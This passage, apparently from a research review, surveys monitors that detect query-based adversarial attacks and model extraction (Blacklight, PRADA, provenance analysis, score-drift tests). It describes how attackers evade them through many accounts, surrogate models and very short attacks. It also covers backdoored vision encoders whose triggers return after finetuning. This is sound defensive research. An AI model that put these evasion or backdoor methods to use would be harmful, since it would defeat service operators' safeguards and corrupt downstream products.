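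The two groups disagree mainly about the value of an account. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, a flagged account is closed and the attacker has to pay for another. Li and colleagues cite studies showing that online attackers commonly control many fake accounts, and an attacker can carry partial results from one to the next. Spreading the queries over many accounts from the start would not save the attacker much, since each account could still send only about 50 similar queries before the next query raised a flag. The detector thus makes an attack more expensive only by the price of the extra accounts, which is almost nothing if the service gives accounts away for free.

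Li and colleagues also criticised the detector's scalability. It had been tested only on CIFAR-10's tiny images, and its search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. A later group trained encoders on ImageNet photographs, but these reached only about 63 per cent accuracy.

### Harmless traffic that repeats itself

Chen and colleagues calibrated their threshold on unrelated photographs in random order, but real customers sometimes send many similar images in a row. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of surveillance camera stills, which are nearly identical because the background never moves. In their tests, a similarity-based detector flagged every sequence of near-identical harmless pictures.

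They added a second check on the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift during the attack, while the scores for camera stills should go up and down without a pattern. A standard statistical test for dependence among the scores, applied to runs of at least 15 similar queries, removed all the false alarms on 300 harmless sequences. The check may do less well on a camera that records fading afternoon light, because the scores could then drift without an attack.

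Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why repetitive traffic is a problem for any detector of this kind. Let $M$ be the average distance between two ordinary inputs, $\delta$ the random change an attacker makes to a picture for one query, and $\alpha$ the false positive rate that the defender accepts. Suppose that the encoder multiplies every distance by a factor between $K_L$ and $K_U$. The defender then cannot set the threshold above $K_U M/(1-\alpha)$, and the share of attack queries that the detector catches is at most

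$$\Pr\!\left[\,\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

When ordinary inputs lie close together, $M$ is small and this ceiling drops. The formula is little help in estimating how much detection a defender gains by tolerating more false alarms, because $1/(1-\alpha)$ only rises from 1.001 to 1.01 as the false-alarm rate goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Hooda and colleagues tested the similarity measures of two later detectors on up to a million pictures from each of two collections. In their tests, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the number of false alarms at a given detection rate rose as the attack queries became more spread out.

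### Stealing a classifier's computing power

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies the same detector to attackers who want free computing rather than a wrong answer. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker puts their own picture, such as one of a skin lesion, inside a frame of carefully chosen noise that makes a classifier of everyday objects sort lesions instead. The attacker decides beforehand what the classifier's labels will stand for, so "tench", "goldfish", "electric ray" and three kinds of shark might all mean one early form of skin cancer.

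An attacker without the model's parameters has to tune the frame through thousands of similar queries. Zheng and colleagues kept the 50 neighbours and the 0.1 per cent rate, and tested two ImageNet classifiers. Reprogramming one of them, AlexNet, to sort lesions with 79.4 per cent accuracy took 43,680 queries and triggered 805 flags, 94 per cent of the maximum possible.

Using a surrogate again made most of the queries unnecessary. An attacker who first tuned the frame on a different downloaded classifier and then refined it on AlexNet reached 78.7 per cent accuracy with 4,680 queries and 78 flags. Zheng and colleagues still consider the detector a useful deterrent, which is fair if an attacker has to open 78 accounts to get a free lesion classifier. They did not test attackers who disguise their queries, and they assumed the detector could store an unlimited number of past queries.

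### Watching for a copy in progress

Before 2019, researchers were already trying to detect attackers who train a copy of the target model on its answers, the method Papernot and colleagues used. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a cloud monitor that continually estimates how much of a model one customer, or several working together, could reconstruct from the answers so far.

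*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) detects attacks from the distances between one customer's queries. For ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Papernot and colleagues' loop moves every pixel by a fixed step, so many of the distances are nearly identical. After 100 queries, PRADA applies a standard test of whether the distances fit a bell curve. On handwritten digits, it flagged the loop after 120 queries, about 20 after the attacker switched from real digits to artificial ones, and raised no false alarms.

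Detection was harder with road signs, because a threshold strict enough to catch every attack also flagged many harmless sequences in which a car photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. The fixed camera caused the same problem. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who hid the pattern among irrelevant queries would need three to ten extra queries for each useful one. They conceded that an attacker with enough accounts could avoid the monitor.

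Later monitors refined the comparison, but most still analysed each account separately. VarDetect, introduced in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), uses a network trained to summarise data to track the distribution of each user's queries. Models copied while VarDetect was running performed poorly and were of little use for transfer attacks. Hooda and colleagues report that another monitor, SEAT, can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

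Copying a language model is harder to detect because each query can look ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compare a window of 1,500 queries with past harmless traffic, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which Grosse and colleagues had applied to batches of digits. Their detector flagged 0.3 per cent of harmless windows and every window made up entirely of an attacker's queries. It flagged 93.7 per cent of windows when a tenth of the queries were the attacker's, and 59 per cent when a twentieth were.

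Judging windows also produces fewer false alarms. Ten million queries a day make about 6,700 windows, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent gives about 20 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, although each one leaves 1,500 queries to investigate.

That rate did not hold on traffic that changes over time. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran a version of the test on real chatbot conversations, setting the threshold from earlier weeks to give 1 per cent false alarms. The actual rate was 11.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues had drawn their harmless test queries from the same collections as their calibration data, so their test did not include any change in what people ask about.

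Khilar mainly studied copying campaigns that spread their queries over many accounts. Monitors that judged accounts one by one caught these in at most 1 per cent of the test weeks. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose questions shifted together caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms. But the attacker controlled 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in those tests. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms low and caught the campaigns reliably. An attacker's share would probably be far smaller at a large provider, even for a campaign like the one Anthropic reported in 2026, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

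Harmless groups cause false alarms here too. When Khilar simulated a team testing a model on a standard set of mathematics questions from ten accounts, the monitor flagged the team about as often as it flagged copying. Some copying campaigns forward the requests of real customers. If those requests match ordinary traffic exactly, no monitor can distinguish the two from the queries alone.

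## Blacklight and later monitors

Blacklight compares each new query with recent queries from every account, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading an attack over many accounts. Li and colleagues posted the design in June 2020 and published a fuller version in 2022. Blacklight flags individual queries, which the service then refuses to answer, whereas the 2019 detector counted similar queries within one account and closed the account after a flag.

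The main difficulty was speed. Comparing one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a million earlier ones, pixel by pixel, took 23 minutes on a six-core server. With a million queries in one shared store, the 2019 detector took 12 seconds for each tiny CIFAR-10 picture, about 240 times as long as classifying it. Li and colleagues also tried a perceptual hash, which is used to find cropped or recoloured copies of a known photograph. It was fast, but it treats loosely similar pictures as the same, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of harmless Flickr photographs and 67 per cent of harmless video frames.

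### Turning a picture into fifty numbers

Blacklight reduces each picture to a short fingerprint in four steps, then compares fingerprints.

1. It coarsens the pixels. It adds a secret random number to each pixel value, wraps any total above the maximum back round to the bottom, and sorts the results into bins 50 brightness levels wide. A change of one or two levels usually leaves a value in the same bin.
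2. It writes the coarse values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbours. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It puts each run through a one-way hash function, which turns it into a long number that looks random. The same run always gives the same number, a slightly different run gives an unrelated one, and nobody can work backwards from the number to the run.
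4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.

If the new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags the query.

Keeping the largest hashes makes the fingerprints of similar pictures comparable. Under the rule in step 4, identical pictures have identical fingerprints, and nearly identical pictures share most of their kept hashes. If Blacklight instead kept 50 hashes at random from each picture, two identical pictures would share fewer than one on average.

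Suppose an attacker alters a CIFAR-10 picture and 30 widely separated values move into different bins. Each value belongs to 20 runs, so 600 hashes change and 2,453, or about 80 per cent, stay the same. The two fingerprints share about 40 of their 50 numbers, well above the threshold.

More generally, let $N$ be the number of runs in each picture and $D$ the number that differ between two pictures. In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues proved that

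$$\Pr(\text{flag}) \le \sum_{k=26}^{50} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}.$$

For two unrelated pictures that share a tenth of their runs, the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly drawn hashes are shared is below one in a trillion. Even with a million stored pictures, a customer's unrelated picture would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being falsely flagged. The risk is higher for pictures with large plain areas, because one stretch of black produces the same runs as another. Li and colleagues therefore used runs of 50 values for handwritten digits, which have black backgrounds, and for the larger ImageNet photographs.

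### One attack from several accounts

The next table shows a made-up service that gives each query a fingerprint of six numbers and refuses any query whose fingerprint shares more than three numbers with an earlier one.

| Query | Account | Picture | Fingerprint | Most numbers shared with one earlier query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Knife | 98, 95, 91, 87, 84, 80 | None | Answered |
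| 2 | B | Beach | 97, 93, 90, 86, 83, 79 | 0 | Answered |
| 3 | C | Another beach | 96, 93, 88, 85, 81, 78 | 1 (query 2) | Answered |
| 4 | D | Knife, slightly altered | 98, 95, 91, 89, 84, 80 | 5 (query 1) | Refused |
| 5 | E | Knife, altered again | 98, 95, 94, 89, 82, 80 | 4 (query 4) | Refused |

Blacklight flags the second knife picture even though a different account sent it. A monitor that checked each account separately would have only one query from each and nothing to compare it with. The two beach pictures share one number, perhaps from a patch of plain sky, but one match is below the threshold, so Blacklight doesn't flag them.

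Query 5 shares only three numbers with the original knife, too few to trigger a flag. But it matches query 4, because Blacklight also stores the fingerprints of refused queries. An attacker who moves away from the original in small steps therefore keeps matching the previous query.

### How early it flags an attack

Li and colleagues tested eight query attacks on four tasks: handwritten digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack started from 1,000 pictures per task, or 500 for ImageNet, and aimed for one particular wrong label. The table shows the ImageNet results for five of the eight attacks, with a limit of 100,000 queries.

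| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Queries flagged | Queries until the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-noise search, with scores | 99% | 11,201 | 99.4% | 2 |
| Random-noise search, label only | 20% | 63,492 | 98.2% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 95.1% | 42 |
| HSJA, a faster Boundary Attack | 99% | 12,402 | 98.7% | 7 |
| SurFree, which estimates no gradient | 100% | 8,783 | 97.6% | 7 |

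Blacklight flagged at least one query in every attack on every task. When the service refused the flagged queries and the attacker continued, no attack succeeded. Some of these results are weak evidence for the defence, since the label-only search had succeeded on just 1 per cent of the digits without it. The evidence is much stronger for the faster attacks, which had almost always succeeded on ImageNet.

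The Boundary Attack was the hardest for Blacklight to detect because its early queries differ considerably from one another. On the three smaller tasks, Blacklight flagged only about 64 per cent of the attack's queries. The attack still failed, even when Li and colleagues let it run for a million queries.

Blacklight also has a text version, which hashes runs of the numbers that represent words. Against three attacks on a film-review classifier, it raised its first flag at the second query and wrongly flagged 0.49 per cent of harmless reviews.

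### False alarms and speed

On pictures from the four tasks, fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless queries shared more than 25 numbers with an earlier query. The rate was 0.37 per cent when Li and colleagues sent a million ImageNet pictures without emptying the store. A larger store gives each new picture more chances of an accidental match.

They then tested Blacklight on harmless pictures that resemble each other, using 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words. It flagged an average of 0.37 per cent, ranging from 0.03 per cent for "fly" to 1.01 per cent for "snail". Before the test they removed about 1,000 exact duplicates per word, roughly 1.3 per cent of the pictures. A real service receives such duplicates, and Blacklight would flag them all. The service could safely exempt exact copies, since an attacker learns nothing from sending the same picture twice.

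The lookup is fast because it works like the index of a book. Each hash points to the stored pictures that contain it, so Blacklight looks up 50 entries and counts which picture appears most often. On CIFAR-10 this took 4 to 8 milliseconds with a million stored queries, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classification, and the time hardly grew as more queries were stored. A graphics card cut the lookup time to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 pictures and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet photographs. Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes.

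### A ceiling on detection

Hooda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how much any monitor of this kind could detect at a given false positive rate. They began with a simplified world, which is easiest to follow when each input is a single number. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each ordinary input lies near its own whole number, with a bell-curve scatter around it.
- The monitor rounds every input to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier input rounded to the same one.
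- The attacker takes one ordinary input and adds random noise to it, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\beta$.

If $\alpha$ is the false positive rate, the share of attack queries that the monitor catches is then at most

$$1 - 2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right](1-\alpha).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, so the factor $2[1-\Phi(0.5/\beta)]$ is the chance that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. Noise that large is enough to make a whole-number input round to a different whole number.

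With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the ceiling on detection is 95 per cent for noise of 0.25, 69 per cent for noise of 0.5 and 39 per cent for noise of 1. Accepting ten times as many false alarms raises the ceiling for noise of 0.5 only to 71 per cent. The false positive rate has so little effect because it enters the proof only as the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor wrongly flags before the attacker adds any noise. The proof assumes that the monitor catches every attack that starts from one of these inputs.

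The previous section gave the general formula, which covers real pictures. Its ceiling comes from a conflict over the threshold $\tau$, the distance below which the monitor flags two pictures. $K_L$ and $K_U$ are again the smallest and largest factors by which the monitor's encoder multiplies a distance. The monitor can catch an attack query only if the attacker's change is no larger than $\tau/K_L$, so the defender wants a large $\tau$. But any two ordinary pictures closer than $\tau/K_U$ will set off a false alarm. If ordinary pictures lie an average distance $M$ apart, a standard result called Markov's inequality implies that

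$$\alpha \ge 1 - \frac{K_U M}{\tau}.$$

A defender who fixes $\alpha$ therefore cannot raise $\tau$ indefinitely, and this limits how large a change the monitor can catch.

This limit on the detection rate is too high to explain the errors of actual monitors. In Blacklight's tests, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than ordinary pictures are. For changes that small, the formula allows a detection rate of nearly 100 per cent. It begins to restrict detection only when the attacker's changes are about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs, and the attacker would learn little about the original picture from the target's answers to such queries.

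The theorem also defines a false positive for a single pair of pictures, but a service compares each new picture with every picture it has stored. With a million stored pictures, keeping false positives to 0.1 per cent of queries requires a rate of about one in a billion per pair. Markov's inequality uses only the average distance between pictures, but false positives at that rate depend on the few ordinary pictures that happen to be very close together.

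In experiments by Hooda and colleagues, the trade-off appeared much sooner. They tested the similarity measures of Blacklight and of PIHA, a 2023 monitor that hashes the pattern of colours in a picture. On ImageNet, both performed worse once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01. In Blacklight's own earlier tests, with a perturbation budget four times the usual one, the monitor detected 40 per cent of Boundary Attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared numbers to 15 raised that to 95 per cent, while the false positive rate rose from zero to 0.74 per cent. Detection of HSJA stayed at 40 per cent.

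### Judging a cluster of queries

Larger perturbations can get past Blacklight, and other researchers have since defeated it and similar monitors with attacks that adapt to the monitor.

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, a different group (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) responded with a monitor that examines the relationships among many queries. The monitor links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless their similarity is very low. Linked queries gradually form a cluster. Each link's weight, from 0 to 1, is the share of hashes the two images have in common, and the monitor adds up the weights in each cluster.

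A cluster's total overlap separates attackers from customers better than its average overlap. Suppose an attacker sends 300 queries, each after the first sharing 20 per cent of its hashes with an earlier one. The cluster has 299 links, and their overlaps add up to about 60. A customer who uploads three shots of the same dog, each after the first sharing 90 per cent of its hashes with the one before, has two links and a total of 1.8. The attacker's total is about 33 times the customer's, even though the attacker's average is less than a quarter of the customer's.

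A standard statistical test then picks out clusters whose totals lie far above the rest. Finally, a small neural network examines the shape of each suspicious cluster. Most query attacks send a burst of variations around one picture, update that picture, and send another burst, while harmless clusters grow irregularly. In a test without this network, the false positive rate rose from almost zero to 5.3 per cent, so the totals alone are not enough to identify an attack.

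Li, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on four image datasets and mixed the attack queries into harmless traffic, so that one query in every hundred was an attack. The table gives the average results.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | Provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Queries until the first flag | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 78% | 88% | 4% |
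| Harmless video frames flagged | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.23% |

Blacklight did much worse than its average against two attacks. In 2024 tests on ImageNet, it flagged 3 per cent of the Boundary Attack's queries and 5 per cent of SurFree's, compared with the 95 and 98 per cent its designers had reported in 2022. One difference is that the 2022 tests aimed for one particular wrong label, while the 2024 tests of these two attacks accepted any wrong label. With any wrong label accepted, SurFree needed only 645 queries on average, instead of 8,783.

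The two groups also disagree about video. Both used YouTube Faces, a collection of clips of well-known people. Blacklight's designers found that their monitor wrongly flagged 1.74 per cent of the frames, while the 2024 study found 31.7 per cent. The choice of frames may explain part of the gap, since the 2022 test covered about 550,000 frames after the removal of exact duplicates, and the 2024 test covered 100 randomly chosen videos and was repeated ten times. In 2026, Lee and colleagues reported results closer to the higher figure. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged 96 of 100 harmless sequences of camera stills scaled for an ImageNet classifier, and all 100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

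Provenance analysis gains accuracy by waiting until a cluster has more than 15 queries before judging it. The attacker therefore gets answers to about the first 20 queries, which hardly matters against attacks that take hundreds.

### Adding the classifier's scores

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a monitor that first collects runs of similar queries, much as Blacklight does but with coarser bins and some random rounding. It then checks whether the classifier's confidence in the original label drifts over each run. The service has these confidence scores even if it sends customers only a label.

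The check measures how far each score predicts the next. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores and $\bar{s}$ their average. The correlation between neighbouring scores is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(s_t-\bar{s})(s_{t+1}-\bar{s})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t-\bar{s})^2}.$$

In its simplest form, which looks one step back, the Ljung–Box test that Lee and colleagues use computes

$$Q = \frac{n(n+2)}{n-1}\,r^2$$

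and asks how often unrelated scores would give a value that high. If the scores fall steadily over 15 queries, as they might under attack, $r$ is 0.8 and $Q$ is 11.7. Unrelated scores would reach that less than once in a thousand runs. Stills from a fixed camera might give an $r$ of 0.1 and a $Q$ of 0.2, which is quite ordinary. The monitor flags a run when the probability falls below 2.5 per cent.

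The researchers compared three monitors on five attacks, hiding the first 50 queries of each attack among dataset pictures and camera stills. They chose the settings of the "tuned" Blacklight for the best overall accuracy on this kind of traffic.

| Data | Rate | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True positives | 97% | 67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | False positives | 31% | 0% | 0% |
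| ImageNet | True positives | 91% | 54% | 100% |
| ImageNet | False positives | 42% | 0% | 6% |

The percentages need some care because Lee and colleagues define both rates as shares of the flagged queries, yet the two don't add up to 100 per cent. The order of the monitors is still clear. On this traffic, Blacklight can either catch nearly everything or avoid flagging harmless camera stills, but not both.

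The new monitor is slow to identify attacks, taking an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Each attack contributed only 50 queries, so many ImageNet attacks had sent nearly all of theirs before the monitor identified them. The monitor adds little overhead, taking about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet image and less than 30 megabytes of memory.

Lee and colleagues also ran adaptive versions of HSJA and the Boundary Attack on 20 pictures from each dataset. None beat the newer monitor within 50,000 queries, while 35 and 55 per cent got past Blacklight on ImageNet. Zero successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. The attacks may also have been weak, because none beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where adaptive versions of the same two attacks succeeded 82 and 98 per cent of the time in the 2024 study.

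### What an operator would have to run

All three groups tested their monitors in the laboratory with recorded attacks and public pictures, and none ran its monitor on a live commercial service. Li and colleagues did consider scale, citing an average of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation. One day of fingerprints at that volume would fill about 480 gigabytes, which a large company can easily store. Fingerprinting the images at 20 milliseconds each would keep about 70 graphics cards busy around the clock.

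At a false positive rate of 0.37 per cent, the service would also refuse 1.1 million harmless images a day. The harm is limited because each customer loses only one answer and keeps their account. On the marketplace, though, some of those customers would be honest sellers who brightened a photograph and uploaded it again.

The operator could also store the account name with each fingerprint. Matches between accounts would suggest which ones belong to the same campaign, a link that a monitor judging each account separately cannot detect. This would work for attacks on one picture but not for copying a language model, because the questions used for copying need not resemble one another.

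### Attacks that send about three queries

Attackers who prepare offline can finish before most of these monitors have received enough queries to detect an attack. The best attack using downloaded surrogate models changed Google Cloud Vision's top label after an average of 2.9 queries.

| Monitor | Fewest related queries before it can flag | Average queries until the first flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector | 51 from one account | 52 to 54 |
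| Blacklight | 2 | 2 to 8 in most tests |
| Provenance analysis | 16 | About 20 |
| Monitor with scores | 15 | 20 to 45 |

Three of the four cannot flag a three-query attack, and lowering their minimums would not help much. For three scores that fall in equal steps, the correlation $r$ in the formula above is zero, so the simplest form of the test detects no trend. For five such scores it is 0.4, and unrelated scores would produce a value of $Q$ that high about a quarter of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit. Their monitor did worst against adaptive attacks that succeeded on 18 and 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, because these attacks needed fewer than ten queries on some pictures. The researchers concede that such short attacks are hard to detect.

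Blacklight can flag an attack at its second query, and the 2020 version of the paper reports tests on short attacks. Li and colleagues reduced their recorded attacks on CIFAR-10 to ten queries each, and Blacklight detected between 31 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the attack method. They also simulated a hypothetical attacker who could compute the target's exact gradient with every query. One such attack needed 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected it every time. Another needed 3.1, and Blacklight detected it 81 per cent of the time.

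That 81 per cent is the nearest thing to a test of the hardest case, but the simulated attacker's queries were successive small steps from one picture. An attacker with surrogates sends finished examples, each made separately, and these may have less in common. The published version includes a test with surrogates, in which Blacklight flagged both attacks at the second query, but those attacks were still long, averaging 1,240 and 1,473 queries.

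The first query is the main obstacle for any similarity monitor, because the monitor has no similar query stored unless the service has already received the original picture. In the surrogate attack on VGG-19, a public classifier, the first example succeeded for 54 per cent of pictures, so even a monitor that flagged every later query could have stopped at most 46 per cent of those attacks. The 2023 attack on Cloud Vision sent each picture once and succeeded 85 per cent of the time, so a perfect similarity monitor would have stopped none of its successes.

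Li and colleagues say that Blacklight cannot defend against examples that transfer from a surrogate. They suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the target on adversarial examples and combines several models of different designs. On CIFAR-10, adding this training to Blacklight reduced the success of Papernot and colleagues' surrogate attack to zero and left Blacklight's detection unchanged. That attack trains its surrogate on the target's outputs and is much weaker than one that starts from 20 pretrained classifiers. The added training probably reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, as a similar addition to the 2019 detector did.

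## What the cases share, where they differ, and how often such attacks happen

In all five main cases, the attackers did part of their work offline with genuine data, but the kinds of data they needed and the traces they left differed greatly.

| Case | Genuine data | Use of pretraining | Size of the change | Queries or submissions | What the owner could see | Defence that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
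| Digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google | 100 to 150 digits, some drawn by hand | Surrogate that learned from the target's answers | 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, plainly visible | 800 to 9,600 in all | Thousands of near-copies of a few pictures | Monitors that look for copying |
| Google Cloud Vision | Public photographs, and classifiers that other people had trained on them | Starting point, smaller search space, or finished examples | About 12 to 16 of 255 levels per pixel | 1 to 8 per picture | One picture or a few | Query monitors, most of which need a longer sequence |
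| AdvFlow on research classifiers | The classifier's training images, or similar ones | Model of normal images | 8 of 255 levels per pixel | About 400 to 1,600 per picture | A long search made up of ordinary-looking pictures | Newer single-input detectors, whose tests left out this kind of attack |
| Bank fraud detectors | 548,833 older transfers from the same banking group | Surrogate that screened planned thefts | Departure from the customer's habits | About 4 to 12 thefts per victim, with no test queries | Every theft, beside the account's history | Retraining on frauds that would have passed |
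| Gmail's file-type model | None for the public model, 20 million files for a private one | Surrogates of the private model | 13 bytes for the public model, 50 for the scrambled one | One email in the live test | One attachment | Scrambling with a secret key |

The easiest data to collect were a hundred digits that researchers drew on a trackpad. The hardest were bank transfer records, which an attacker would probably have to steal. Photographs are the easiest case overall because other people have already published good models trained on them, so an attacker doesn't need to collect data or train a model.

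The sizes of the changes cannot be compared across cases because they are measured by visibility for photographs, by altered bytes for attachments, and by fit with a customer's habits for transfers.

### The argument that the combination evades detection

The argument has three premises.

1. A detector that judges one input at a time misses a small change.
2. A detector that judges a sequence of inputs needs a sequence.
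3. Pretraining on genuine data removes most of the sequence.

If all three conditions hold, neither kind of detector has much evidence of an attack. Each condition holds in some of the cases, but the three don't all hold in the same cases.

A small change to a single input can still be easy to detect. With the same perturbation budget, the AdvFlow attack was hard to detect on CIFAR-10 only after its flow model had been trained on normal images.

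A test from the malware field points the same way. *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021) describes how the security company Kaspersky attacked one of its own malware-detecting networks. Its researchers then scored each file several times with random parts of the network switched off. The scores of altered malware varied much more than those of unaltered malware. A threshold on that variation caught half of the altered files, which had evaded the network, while wrongly flagging about 10 per cent of the unaltered malware. Because the comparison was only with other malware, the 10 per cent figure does not show how many of customers' clean files the test would flag. The attack was also not designed to evade this test.

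A sequence detector needs a sequence by definition, so the useful question is how short that sequence can be. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier while Blacklight compared each query with the previous 50. The paper counts rounds, which are attack steps that can each take several queries. The attacker won a trial by getting a wrong label before the monitor raised an alarm. One attack had access to the classifier's gradient, which favors the attacker, and the other, the Square Attack, saw only the scores.

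| Attack | Classifier | Attacker won, of 100 | Average rounds in those wins | Monitor won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gradient | Ordinary | 41 | 1.1 | 59 |
| With the gradient | Adversarially trained | 7 | 1.3 | 93 |
| Square Attack | Ordinary | 24 | 2.2 | 76 |
| Square Attack | Adversarially trained | 13 | 3.3 | 87 |

The successful attackers won almost at once. Adversarial training helped the monitor because it made the attacks longer. Without a monitor, the gradient attack needed 2.2 rounds on average against the ordinary classifier and 6.9 against the adversarially trained one. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.1 to 82.6 per cent.

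Eykholt and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks are highly visible, because an attacker has to probe the target many times before succeeding. This is true of the attacks they tested, but not of the 2023 attack on Cloud Vision, which sent each altered picture only once. They briefly acknowledge that if the attacker already has a finished adversarial input, only a robust model helps.

Whether pretraining removes the sequence of queries depends on what the attacker uses it for. On Cloud Vision, a starting point from public classifiers removed most of the queries. AdvFlow's model of normal images helped it defeat single-input detectors but made its searches against ordinary classifiers longer, and building surrogates of MetaMind's classifier took thousands of its answers. Neither AdvFlow nor the Cloud Vision attacks used pretraining both to defeat such detectors and to shorten the sequence.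 An attack that did both might satisfy the whole argument, but none of these cases did.

### Where the argument fails

The bank's attacker sent no test queries, yet the random forest still caught most of the attacks. Each submission was a theft, and stealing a useful sum took several. Pretraining can remove the probing from a campaign, but the attacker must still repeat the attack if the goal requires it. The seller with one knife photograph needs to succeed only once, as does someone emailing a malicious file to a chosen person. Spammers, card thieves and others who profit by volume must make many submissions, so they face the same risk of detection as the bank's attacker if the defender can link those submissions to one another.

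Gmail's secret key protects its model in a different way. Surrogates trained without the key approximate the real model poorly, however many genuine files the attacker has, and attacks built on them succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

A query monitor is also more useful when fewer attackers succeed with their first submission. On Cloud Vision 85 per cent did, so few would need to submit again. If only 20 per cent did, the other 80 per cent would have to give up or send more queries, which the monitor could detect. In theory, a key and a monitor therefore protect better together than either does alone. It is uncertain how well similarity monitors would work on attachments, since malware authors already produce many dissimilar variants of the same program.

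The Cloud Vision results remain the best support for the argument, but several of their conditions may not hold elsewhere. The attacker could download good models for the same task and needed only one accepted picture, no secret key was applied to the input, and any wrong label counted as a success.

### When the victim installs the attacker's model

One version of the staged attack has almost no online stage. The attacker pretrains and publishes a model, and the victim builds a product on it. By the earlier definitions, this is backdoor poisoning rather than evasion of a clean model. It belongs here because the attacker again uses genuine data, a faint perturbation and a model prepared in advance.

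*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studied such an attack on vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features on which a developer can build a classifier. Developers usually download an encoder from a public source and finetune it, meaning they continue training it on their own pictures. The attacker trains the encoder to link a faint pattern, called the trigger, to one label, then trains it further until the link no longer shows. A developer who tests the downloaded encoder finds nothing wrong, but finetuning it on their own clean pictures restores the link.

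Victims could easily disrupt earlier attacks of this kind by accident. One fell from 99 per cent success to zero when the victim retrained every layer of the network instead of only the last ones. Jin and colleagues designed theirs to survive full retraining and a change of dataset. In one test, the attacker had one collection of aerial photographs and the victim finetuned on another, with no pictures in common. After finetuning, the trigger made a standard network design label 87 per cent of pictures of other things as "parking lot", compared with 18 per cent for the best earlier attack. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89 per cent, about the same as with the rival attacks.

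The advantage was less clear on microscope slides of tissue, where the target label was "no tumour". The victim trained the model on slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from a fourth. On 72 per cent (±12 points) of the slides that showed a tumour, the model found the tumour without the trigger and missed it with the trigger. The best earlier attack managed 63 per cent (±16 points). The new attack's more commonly quoted success rate, 92 per cent, includes slides that had no tumour.

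Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six either failed to remove the trigger reliably, made the model less useful, or removed the trigger only until the next round of clean finetuning brought it back. The seventh detected and repaired the problem, but only in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions.

This attack is an extreme case for the detection argument. The attacker sends the deployed product no queries until the day of use, the developer's training data are clean, and the accuracy is normal. Only the encoder's origin remains visible. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack whose trigger differs from picture to picture. Its triggered pictures stay close to clean ones in the encoder's features, much as AdvFlow's stayed close to clean images. Wang, Hasan and colleagues state that the attack applies only when customers take an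 encoder from an untrusted source. Jin and colleagues' attacker must also guess the victim's task well enough to collect a small dataset for it.

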